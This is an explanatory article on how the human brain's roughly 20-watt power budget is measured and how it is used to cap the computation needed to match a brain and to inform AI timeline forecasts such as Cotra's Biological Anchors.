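# The human brain's 20-watt power budget in arguments about AI

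## Where does the 20-watt figure come from, and what does the brain spend it on?

The adult human brain runs on roughly 20 watts. Physiologists calculated this figure from the brain's blood flow and oxygen use. People who write about artificial intelligence have since used it to set an upper limit on the computation needed to match a brain, to inform forecasts of when machines will do so, and to argue that AI hardware is wasteful. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Joseph Carlsmith uses the brain's energy budget to set an upper bound on its computation. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) uses a lower figure, 12 watts, to argue that a superintelligent machine would need far more energy than civilisation can supply.

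A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A 20 W brain uses about 1.7 million joules a day, or about 410 kilocalories of food. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers in a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations the computer does per second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

### Two routes to the number

Physiologists infer the brain's power from the oxygen it removes from the blood. Glucose supplies almost all of the brain's energy, and burning it releases about 20 J per millilitre of oxygen used. *The Nitrous Oxide Method for the Quantitative Determination of Cerebral Blood Flow* (Kety and Schmidt, 1948) described a way to measure the brain's oxygen use in conscious people.

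Their subjects breathed a mixture containing 15% nitrous oxide for ten minutes. The gas dissolves in the brain, and the brain does not consume it. Meanwhile the experimenters took paired blood samples from an artery and from the internal jugular vein at the base of the skull, which drains the brain. Whatever gas the brain has absorbed must equal what the arteries brought minus what the veins carried off (the Fick principle), and this fixes the blood flow:

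flow per 100 g of brain per minute = 100 × V₁₀ × S ÷ ∫(A − V) dt

A and V are the concentrations of the gas in arterial and venous blood, and the integral runs over the ten minutes. V₁₀ is the venous concentration at the end, when the brain and venous blood have reached equilibrium. S is the ratio of the gas's concentration in the brain to its concentration in the blood at equilibrium, which was very close to 1 in experiments on dogs and on human brain tissue. The brain's oxygen use is the blood flow multiplied by the oxygen the blood loses as it passes through the brain.

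In 14 healthy young men lying at rest, Kety and Schmidt found that blood flow averaged 54 mL per 100 g of brain per minute, and that the brain took up 6.3 mL of oxygen from every 100 mL of blood. Oxygen use averaged 3.3 mL per 100 g per minute, with a standard deviation of 0.4 between individuals. Blood from the face and scalp could have entered the jugular samples, but in a dye test of eight patients this contamination averaged only 2.6%. Kety and Schmidt acknowledged that their method might give results several per cent too low.

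The physiologist Louis Sokoloff later gave a slightly higher value, 3.5 mL per 100 g per minute, in a handbook chapter that BioNumbers' *Average rate of oxygen consumption of the brain* quotes (BioNumbers is a Harvard database of biological quantities). For a brain of 1,400 g that makes 49 mL of oxygen per minute, and the rest is multiplication:

49 mL per minute × 20 J per mL = 980 J per minute ≈ 16 J per second = 16 W

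Kety and Schmidt's own average gives 15 W, and one standard deviation either side gives a range of 13.5 to 17 W.

A simpler method starts with the power used by the whole body. A resting adult uses 80 to 100 W, and some writers prefer the 100 W figure for comparisons with machines. The brain accounts for about 20% of the total, or 16 to 20 W. Hypertextbook's *Power of a Human Brain*, a collection of published figures, gets its 20 W this way. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 20% is itself a ratio of oxygen measurements, Sokoloff's 49 mL per minute divided by the body's total. If 49 mL is 20% of the total, the body uses about 245 mL per minute, or 82 W, and the brain uses about 16 W. The estimate for the brain rises to 20 W when the body's power is rounded up to 100 W.

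### Why published figures run from 10 to 25 W

*Information Thermodynamics* (2024) gives 10 to 20 W for the brain, and *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) gives about 17 W. Some higher figures are calculated from the whole body's energy use. A daily food intake of 2,400 kilocalories averages 116 W, and a fifth of that is 23 W. But the brain's share is a fifth of resting metabolism, and the 116 W also includes energy used for movement. Some comparisons across species put the human brain's share nearer a quarter, which would be 25 W for a resting metabolism of 100 W.

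Estimates of the brain's power are also higher when based on glucose uptake than on oxygen uptake. BioNumbers' *Relationship between oxygen and glucose metabolism in normal young adult human brain* quotes Sokoloff's figures of 156 micromoles of oxygen and 31 of glucose per 100 g of brain per minute. Burning one molecule of glucose takes six of oxygen, so the oxygen is enough to burn only 26 of the 31 micromoles of glucose, and about 16% goes unburned. Complete combustion releases about 2.8 million joules per mole of glucose, so a 1,400 g brain would use 20 W if it burned all the glucose, but the 26 micromoles it does burn give 17 W.

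The lower figures raise the separate question of what counts as the brain's energy. Cells capture part of the energy from glucose in ATP, the molecule that carries usable energy inside cells, and lose the rest as heat. Jamadar and colleagues give a yield of 30 to 32 ATP molecules per molecule of glucose. A mole of ATP delivers roughly 50,000 J under the conditions inside a cell, so the ATP made from a mole of glucose holds 1.5 to 1.6 million of the glucose's 2.8 million joules, a little over half. A brain that burns glucose at 17 W therefore gets 9 or 10 W as ATP. Both numbers are correct, but they differ by a factor of nearly two, so a writer who gives one without saying which it is can mislead readers.

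The heat of combustion is the natural basis for comparing the brain with a computer because it includes all the energy that goes in, as an electricity meter reading does. On that basis, 17 W is the best-supported value and 20 W is a convenient rounding. The 3 W difference doesn't affect most of the arguments about AI, which depend on orders of magnitude.

### Counting ions

A neuron at rest keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane and most potassium ions inside, which maintains a voltage across the membrane called the resting potential. An action potential, or nerve impulse, is a brief reversal of that voltage in which channels open, sodium flows in, and potassium flows out. At a synapse, the junction with another neuron, the impulse triggers the release of a transmitter, usually glutamate. Glutamate opens channels that let more sodium into the receiving cell. Pumps in the membrane then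 push the sodium back out, using one ATP molecule for every three ions.

That exchange rate lets researchers calculate a signal's energy use without measuring heat or oxygen. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) did this for rodents in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. (Grey matter holds the cell bodies and most of the synapses; white matter is mainly long insulated fibres.) For the action potential, they multiplied the membrane's capacitance by the change in voltage to get the minimum charge that sodium must carry into the cell. They then multiplied this by four, Alan Hodgkin's estimate for the squid giant axon, where the inward sodium current and the outward potassium current overlap in time and partly cancel, so more sodium has to enter. Dividing the number of sodium ions by three gave the number of ATP molecules used. They applied the same method to the currents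 that glutamate triggers, then added the ATP used to release and recycle the glutamate.

BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* reproduces the calculation. Each impulse uses 3.84 × 10⁸ ATP molecules for the action potential and another 3.28 × 10⁸ for processes involving glutamate. At four impulses per second, near the top of the plausible range for the average rate, a neuron uses 2.85 × 10⁹ ATP molecules per second on signaling. Maintaining the resting potential brings the total to 3.29 × 10⁹. Action potentials account for 47% of this, the effects of glutamate on receiving cells 34%, the resting potential 13% and glutamate recycling 3%.

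In this budget, energy use depends heavily on the firing rate. One extra impulse per neuron per second would raise oxygen use by 145 mL per 100 g of grey matter per hour, or 2.4 mL per minute. That is about two-thirds of what 100 g of human brain uses for all purposes, though the estimate is for rodent tissue, which uses more energy per gram to begin with. Sokoloff (1977), in *Relation between physiological function and energy metabolism in the central nervous system*, reported preliminary metabolic rates in monkeys that were only a third to a half of those in rats, which he attributed to looser packing of cells and more white matter. Attwell and Laughlin used the energy needed for each impulse to predict that brains would save energy by representing information with at most 15% of neurons active at the same time.

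Attwell and Laughlin, whom writers on AI often cite for the human brain's 20 W, did not measure that figure. Their paper opens by saying that the brain accounts for 20% of the body's resting metabolism. According to BioNumbers' *Percent of resting metabolism that is attributed to brain*, they credit that percentage to earlier work by Kety, by Sokoloff, and by Rolfe and Brown. Their own contribution was a breakdown of the brain's energy use in rodents.

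### What changed in 2012

Recordings by Carter and Bean in 2009 showed that the squid is a poor guide to mammals. In the pyramidal cells of the mammalian cortex, the sodium and potassium currents hardly overlap, and the cell admits only 1.24 times the minimum sodium, compared with the four times that Attwell and Laughlin had assumed. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, put the new factor into the old model. The estimated energy used by action potentials fell by 69%, and the predicted energy the cortex uses to send and receive nerve signals fell by 32%, from 30 to 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. The largest use of signalling energy was now the current through glutamate receptors in the receiving cells.

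| Share of signalling energy (rodent) | Cerebral cortex, Attwell and Laughlin | Cerebral cortex, Howarth and colleagues | Cerebellar cortex, Howarth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action potentials | 47% | 21% | 17% |
| Receptors in receiving cells | 34% | 50% | 22% |
| Resting potential | 13% | 20% | 54% |
| Transmitter release | about 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Transmitter recycling | 3% | 4% | 3% |

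The cerebellum, which sits at the back of the brain and helps control movement, uses energy very differently. It contains enormous numbers of tiny granule cells with long axons, and holding those axons at their resting voltage takes most of its energy. A single percentage for the share of energy the brain uses for impulses therefore leaves out large differences between regions, even within one animal.

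### Upkeep

The brain uses some of its energy for work other than signalling, such as rebuilding cells' internal skeletons, making lipids and proteins, and moving materials along axons. Estimates of this housekeeping share vary. Attwell and Laughlin's work implied 25% for rodent cortical grey matter. Howarth and colleagues got 38% for the cerebellum by subtracting predicted signalling energy from the measured total, and older studies of the whole brain gave figures as high as 50%. The lower estimate of the energy used by an action potential raises the cortical share. Measured energy use in rat cortex is 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, so if signalling uses 20.4, between 38% and 59% is left for other work, provided the model has missed no signalling.

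Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, put the non-signalling share at about 45%, based on experiments that shut down the sodium pump. To find out where that energy goes, they kept brain slices from ten-day-old rats alive in a bath, blocked specific processes with drugs, and measured the oxygen level. Blocking the turnover of actin, a protein that gives the cell its shape, cut oxygen use by 25%. Blocking the turnover of microtubules, the cell's internal struts, cut it by 22%, and blocking lipid and protein synthesis together cut it by 18%. These percentages are for slices of infant brain with almost no signalling, and an adult brain may well differ.

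Estimates also disagree because they define signalling differently. Jamadar and colleagues report a budget in which signalling uses 70% of the energy in grey matter but only 18% in white matter. The resting potential is counted as non-signalling work in that budget, whereas Howarth and colleagues count it as signalling.

Levy and Calvert (2021) instead divided the human cortex's energy use into communication and computation. They counted impulses along axons and transmitter release as communication, and the combining of inputs within a neuron as computation. They found that communication uses about 35 times as much power, 3.5 W of ATP against 0.1 W. This is hard to reconcile with the budget of Howarth and colleagues, in which currents in receiving cells, the closest category to combining inputs, use half of the signalling energy. The two studies categorise energy use differently and model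 different species. The factor of 35 comes from one model and is much less certain than the 20 W total. If it is even roughly right, though, very little of the brain's power goes to anything that resembles arithmetic.

### The cost of thinking hard

Mental effort barely changes the brain's total power use. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thought raises the brain's glucose use by about 5%, or about 1 W for a brain that uses 17 to 20 W. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) is based on this finding. *The restless brain* (2015) traces the observation to work by Sokoloff, Kety and their colleagues more than half a century earlier, and Sokoloff wrote in 1977 that researchers had generally found no change in whole-brain metabolism during ordinary changes in mental activity.

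Energy use in individual regions does change with activity. When Sokoloff and his co-workers plugged rats' ears with wax and kept them in a soundproof room, glucose use in the auditory parts of the brain fell by 35% to 60%. In people, when energy use rises in the regions that work on a task, it falls in relative terms in the "default mode" regions, which are most active at rest, so the changes partly offset each other. Sleep probably affects the brain's energy use more than mental effort does. In one part of the rodent cortex, neurons fire about half as often during sleep as when the animal is running about, and Howarth and colleagues expect the energy used there for impulses and synapses to fall by about half as well.

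Much of the baseline is housekeeping, and some of it is neural activity unrelated to the current task, such as consolidating memories. Jamadar and colleagues also point to theoretical work on why the baseline is so high. Constant background firing lets a region increase its activity quickly with little extra energy, whereas a much quieter brain would be slow to start a new task. On that view, the 1 W used for mental effort depends on the rest, and anyone estimating the energy behind a human thought has to decide whether to count 1 W or all 20.

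## Does the power budget cap the computation needed to match a brain?

If every operation in the brain uses at least a known amount of energy, dividing the brain's power by that amount gives the maximum number of operations it can perform per second. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989) did this calculation for nerve impulses in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*. He defined the basic operation as the movement of an impulse along one millimetre of axon, because a brain couldn't compute unless impulses carried information from one synapse to the next.

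Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath, myelin, with a short bare gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. The membrane stores charge like a capacitor. Each jump discharges about a millimetre of it, which the cell then has to recharge. Merkle put the capacitance of one gap and the sheathed stretch beside it at 9 × 10⁻¹³ farads, and the voltage driving sodium inwards at 0.11 V:

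energy per millimetre = ½ × 9 × 10⁻¹³ × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ J

Merkle started from a textbook figure of 25 W for the brain and rounded it down to 10 W, because much of the energy isn't used for computing. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ of these steps per second. The true number should be lower, because he assumed small gaps and left out some energy losses, and larger or unsheathed axons use more energy.

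He then converted steps into synaptic operations, each of which is one impulse arriving at one synapse. People can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which is enough time for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses in a row, at a millisecond each. The signal travels roughly 100 mm in that time, or one millimetre per synapse, so the ceiling is 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second. This conversion is the least reliable part of the estimate, because it counts only the synapses that a signal crosses in sequence, and an impulse reaches many others on the way. For comparison, Merkle's two other estimates were 10¹⁶, from multiplying 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 impulses per second, and 10¹² to 10¹⁴, from scaling up the computation done by the retina. He settled on a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

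A cap of this kind depends on which operation is counted. If neurons also do useful computing by a process that uses far less energy than an impulse, 10 W could power much more computation than Merkle's cap allows.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any task a brain can perform, given the right software and ample memory. His colleague Ajeya Cotra needed an answer for her forecast of when AI would arrive. Carlsmith looked for a cap that would hold whatever the brain's operations turned out to be. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. One of them, the limit method, treats the erasure of a bit as the basic operation, because erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy in any physical system.

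A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states. Setting it to 0, whatever it was before, leaves one. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in, and by the second law of thermodynamics total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. They gain it as heat. Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961, and the result now has the name Landauer's principle:

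energy per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.69. Most physicists accept the principle. In 2012 experimenters erased a bit stored in the position of a microscopic particle, and the heat released approached the predicted minimum as they slowed the erasure.

The brain sheds its heat through the blood and skull, so the relevant temperature is that of the body, 310 K:

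1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit

20 W ÷ 3 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second

An ordinary FLOP erases bits because it takes in two numbers and returns one. Someone who has only the answer 81 can't tell whether the inputs were 58 and 23 or 60 and 21. An operation on two n-bit numbers loses about n bits, so a computer running on 20 W at body temperature could perform at most about 10²¹ 8-bit FLOPs per second. The steps inside the operation erase bits too. The most efficient current digital multiplier design that Carlsmith cites erases 8n² bits when it multiplies two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the cap to about 10¹⁹ FLOPs per second. Carlsmith gives this lower figure little weight. Analogue circuits can multiply with 4 to 8 transistors, while a digital circuit uses about 3,000, and the brain might work more like an analogue circuit.

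### Bricks, mortar and reversible computing

These figures apply to a machine that performs ordinary FLOPs, and the brain may not be one. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs from the mortar in the old one, with FLOPs as the bricks and bit erasures as the mortar. Suppose each brick takes a pound of mortar and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough to replace it. If it is steel with a little mortar, replacing it with brick could take far more. The cap of 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second therefore also caps the FLOP/s needed to match the brain only if matching it takes no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases.

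Reversible computing shows that this is not logically guaranteed. A reversible computer keeps enough information to undo every step. For example, it can add 58 and 23 by turning the pair (58, 23) into the pair (58, 81), and subtracting 58 from 81 recovers the 23. No information is lost, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for the step. Any computation can in theory be done this way. The saved information would soon fill the memory, but Charles Bennett showed that the machine can avoid this by running a few steps, copying the result, running backwards to clear its workspace, and continuing from the copy. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, puts the slow-down at a factor of two or three at worst.

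David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute doubts that the method saves any energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he argues that reusing the computer requires erasing the old input and everything stored along the way, which uses up any energy the method saved. Riedel thinks this objection is weak, because most interesting computations need far more memory for their intermediate steps than for their inputs and outputs. Carlsmith leaves the dispute open. If Wolpert were right, the limit method would be stronger, because a brain would have to erase bits to compute.

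### Does the brain erase a bit per useful operation?

The power budget would cap the computation needed to match a brain if it were also true that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit on average and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation.

Some arguments for the first claim are about algorithms. Programs that people write erase bits constantly. Riedel adds that perception consists largely of throwing information away: trillions of photons bounce off a flying rock towards the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a choice between dodging left and dodging right. Jared Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) that he expects computing systems in general to erase roughly one bit per operation, because they rarely do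 a long series of complicated things to a bit before discarding it.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, rejects the idea that computation erases bits by default. His example, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), is a protein that could multiply large matrices directly. Under Landauer's principle, it could do this with almost no energy if the multiplication were reversible, and reversible multiplications would be just as useful for deep learning. If biology had such a component, brains could have relied on it from the start. Christiano concludes that the energy needed to erase bits can't by itself limit the FLOP/s needed to match a brain. The algorithmic arguments are based on how people and familiar machines compute, so they're weak evidence about a system whose methods nobody knows.

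Christiano nevertheless thinks the cap is almost certainly high enough, because the brain's components would have to waste almost no energy to perform more than one FLOP per kT ln 2, and the ones that physiologists have measured waste a great deal. A single impulse in the cortex dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. Even split among the 1,000 to 10,000 synapses of an average neuron, that is a million kT or more per synapse. One molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT, enough in principle to erase 36 bits.

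Christiano would bet that the brain needs at least 10 ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. Carlsmith puts the brain's maximum supply at about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules per second, so if Christiano is right, matching the brain would take no more than about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The supply estimate is generous because it assumes that all 20 W is available as ATP, rather than about half.

Kaplan gives physical reasons to expect the brain to waste energy throughout. Neurons are warm and large for nearly waste-free computation, and making their signals strong enough to stand out from noise generates heat. They also rely on diffusion, which always increases entropy. Nearly waste-free computation would need a specialised component in a protected environment inside each neuron. He also finds it implausible that neurons perform large amounts of hidden computation, because they differ little between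 species and the simplest animals have very few.

There is some evidence on the other side. Wolpert helped to show that ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins, work within about two orders of magnitude of Landauer's limit. He expects neurons to be much less efficient, but says he doesn't know. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank, who works on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratory, points to the chemical reactions that keep a cell in balance. These run close to equilibrium and might do something useful for less than one kT per operation. Nobody has shown or ruled out that such effects matter to thought. Frank guesses that they would add little to the work of simulating a brain.

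The second claim gets less attention and could also be false. Wolpert warns that the brain's chemistry may directly perform some operations that take a lot of computation to simulate in silicon, so copying how the brain works could take many FLOPs per erased bit. Riedel accepts the claim if a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead, and he would find it "fairly shocking" if one couldn't. The claim does leave a good deal of slack, because it allows a whole FLOP for every erased bit and a FLOP consists of many simple logic operations. Riedel and Frank both consider those operations a better unit for this argument.

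### Carlsmith's verdict

All four experts in the physics of information or computing were willing to use Landauer's principle to limit erasures in the brain, but they differed over what follows from that limit. Riedel was very convinced of the limit and thought it very reasonable to infer that fewer than 10²² FLOP/s would match the brain. Kaplan called this a reasonable but very loose bound, and compared it to using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election. Wolpert accepted the erasure limit as a first, back-of-the-envelope calculation. He said a rigorous version would be a large research project because Landauer's original formula covers a simple case, while the brain is an open system that performs many computations at once. Frank accepted the erasure limit but was reluctant to say anything about the FLOP/s. Open Philanthropy's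 endnotes to the report add two sceptics, Stephen Larson and the philosopher of physics David Wallace. Larson thought the brain might compute in ways that need no erasures.

Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, and he thought that 10²¹ or 10²⁰ was probably more than enough too. He acknowledged that his conclusion depends little on Landauer's principle. The arguments that persuaded him most were about hardware, and they estimate the FLOPs needed to replace neurons directly from the energy the neurons dissipate, without counting bit erasures. Such an argument could use the energy of an ATP molecule just as well as kT ln 2. He also relied partly on the judgment of his interviewees, whom he did not choose to be representative. The cap is therefore an informed judgment about biology, and a reader who suspects that neurons contain unknown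 machinery that wastes almost no energy can reject it without denying any physics.

### How much room the cap leaves

Carlsmith's own best estimate comes from what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to perform its tasks. He assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 impulses per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second. One FLOP per operation covers the simplest model, and 100 would cover more complicated synapses and some forms of learning, so the range is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling how 10¹¹ neurons decide when to fire gives the same range, from 100 FLOP/s per neuron for the crudest model to a million for one that tracks the membrane's voltage in detail.

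He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10²¹. The cap is almost seven orders of magnitude above his best guess and nearly five above the top of his range.

The power budget gives a much tighter figure if, as Merkle assumed, impulses do the computing. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, an impulse in the cortex uses 2.4 × 10⁹ ATP molecules. If the whole brain makes 10²⁰ molecules per second and uses them all for impulses like that one, it can produce at most 4 × 10¹⁰ impulses per second, or less than one for every two neurons. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, this comes to between 4 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, which is 5 to 50 times below Merkle's ceiling and inside Carlsmith's range. Most of the disagreement is about how many FLOPs each operation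 is worth, which this calculation does not address.

The looser cap is useful mainly against very high estimates. In an informal poll at a workshop on simulating whole brains, participants favoured levels of detail that would need 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram has estimated that simulating the brain's molecules in real time would take 4 × 10²⁹. If the cap holds, the brain's tasks do not require computation on the scale of 10²² FLOP/s or more. A molecular simulation might still need that much, because simulating a machine's parts can take far more computing than the machine itself performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a graphics chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, for which budgeting one FLOP per transistor per clock cycle would suggest 2 × 10¹⁹. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that anyone who believes the brain's computation needs much more than 10²² FLOP/s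 should have an answer to the energy argument, which seems fair.

The uncertainty in the brain's power use hardly matters here. The table gives the cap in operations per second at half and double the usual 20-watt figure.

| Assumed minimum per operation | 10 W | 20 W | 40 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit erasure | 3 × 10²¹ | 7 × 10²¹ | 1 × 10²² |
| 8 bit erasures (simplest 8-bit FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁰ | 9 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |
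| One ATP molecule | 1 × 10²⁰ | 2 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 ATP molecules | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 512 bit erasures (digital multiplier) | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

The cap changes by a factor of four across a row and by a factor of about 500 down a column. Subtracting the energy the brain spends on upkeep, perhaps 40% of the total, changes the cap less than halving the power would. The brain would have to run on about 0.3 milliwatts for the one-erasure cap to fall even to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range.

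## What does the power budget say about when AI arrives and how far hardware can improve?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Biological Anchors, Cotra (2020) used an estimate of the FLOP/s needed to match a brain to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive. TAI means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To get from the brain estimate to a date, Cotra also estimated how much computation it would take to train a brain-sized model, and when somebody could afford it.

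Cotra started from a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, based on Carlsmith's work, and raised it to 10¹⁶ for an AI model built with the methods of 2020. A model of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its training would then take:

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time it needs to process as much as a person does in one second. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds the model must run before anyone can tell whether it did well. KP^α is the number of such trials, which grows with the number of parameters P. Cotra considered horizons from a second to 32 years, and her median training requirements ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. She gave this approach 65% of the weight in her forecast and split another 25% among three others, based on the size of the human genome,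 the brain's computation over one lifetime, and the computation done by all animals over evolution. She kept 10% for the chance that all of these estimates were too low. After projecting cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets, she got a median date of 2052.

### Where the watts come in

Power enters Cotra's estimate in the step from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, not in the formula itself. For that step, she had to guess how a designed machine would compare with an evolved one. Part of her evidence was a short survey by Paul Christiano that compared human inventions with their natural counterparts.

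| Human artefact | Measure | Compared with nature |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panel | Efficiency | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay the energy used to make it | 10,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy use | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip | FLOP per joule | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 graphics chip | Energy to manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Locomotion | Energy use | 100 times worse |
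| Dialysis machine | Energy use | 1,000 times worse |
| Light sensor | Performance at a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |

The entry for the V100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI when Cotra was writing, is easy to reproduce. At about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 300 W, the chip performs 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. A 20 W brain performing 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gets 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, or 15 to 150 times as many as the chip. Christiano initially got a factor of 300 because he assumed half as many FLOP/s for the chip and used only the higher figure for the brain. He then divided that by about ten, partly because the chip works at 16-bit precision and moves more data per operation than he thought a brain would need.

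Some of the other entries are rough. Christiano guessed from the kidneys' weight that they use about 0.5 W, compared with an average of 170 W for a dialysis machine. But kidneys use more energy than their weight suggests, about 7% of a resting body's total, or 6 W, so the true ratio is closer to 30 than 300. The manufacturing figures are also rough because they come from converting dollars into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The general direction is still probably right. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, compared albatrosses and butterflies with nine flying machines and also found that nature had the most energy-efficient flight.

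Christiano typically found a gap in running efficiency of two to three orders of magnitude, but Cotra gave his survey no formal weight and adjusted by one. She also compared AI systems with animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation, and thought it reasonable to call AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, about as sophisticated as a bee. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing the forecast in *Biological Anchors* (2022), could not work out what that comparison meant. Cotra also lowered her estimate by about an order of magnitude because a useful AI doesn't need every skill that evolution gave people. Her final figure was a judgment, and she widened the uncertainty around it by two orders of magnitude.

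Cotra estimated that this one order of magnitude adds about two orders to the training requirement, because a larger model also needs more training data. She assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years, while chip prices and the computation needed would each halve about every two and a half. At those rates, a hundredfold increase takes about five years to cover. Using Christiano's full two to three orders would have added another five to ten years.

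The survey affected the lifetime anchor more directly. A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra compared running a brain to an artefact's energy use, and growing a brain to the artefact's manufacture. For manufacture, she read the survey as showing a gap of three to five orders of magnitude. This was one of her reasons for multiplying the lifetime figure by 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP. She gave this anchor only 5% of the weight, so the increase had little effect on the forecast.

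### Counting evolution's energy

For the evolution anchor, Cotra supposed that our ancestors' world had held about 10²¹ animals at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode worm's:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The population and the computation per worm are both very uncertain. Total computation can also be estimated from energy, because the amount of sunlight reaching the Earth is known fairly well. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt from a 2023 mentoring programme, reviews a calculation of this kind by the researcher Ege Erdil.

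Erdil divided an energy budget for the planet of 4 × 10²⁴ J a year by Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, this allows 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. He then reduced this figure for four reasons. The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than 3 K. A FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. Real systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times the minimum energy. Most sunlight does not contribute to evolution, which lowers the figure by another factor of 100 to 1,000. Erdil settled on 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. Using his largest and smallest reductions gives a range of 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶ FLOP over the same period.

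Ahuja and Schmidt thought Landauer's limit was far too generous, so they converted energy to FLOP at the human brain's rate instead. They argued that this still gives an upper bound, since the average joule of sunlight surely supports less computation than a joule used by a brain. Their bound is 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and their best guess is about 9 × 10³⁷. When they used the energy of a person's whole diet instead of only the brain's share, the bound fell to 2 × 10⁴⁰.

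The closeness to Cotra's 10⁴¹ is weak confirmation. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 W gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, and at that rate a billion years of Erdil's energy budget comes to 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Getting from there to 6 × 10⁴⁰ requires further assumptions, such as how little sunlight reaches a nervous system, that lower the total by more than six orders of magnitude. Converting energy to FLOP also requires an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, which brings back the uncertainty that the energy method was meant to avoid.

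The energy limit also applies only to what happened on Earth. Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge that simulating it could take more computation, and their review includes a blogger's estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating evolution atom by atom.

### Why not forecast from watts directly?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He wrote that the brain runs on about 20 W, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 W. They could already do so in 2000, when an ordinary Celeron processor drew about 20 W and performed 5 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, two million times fewer than Cotra's estimate for the brain.

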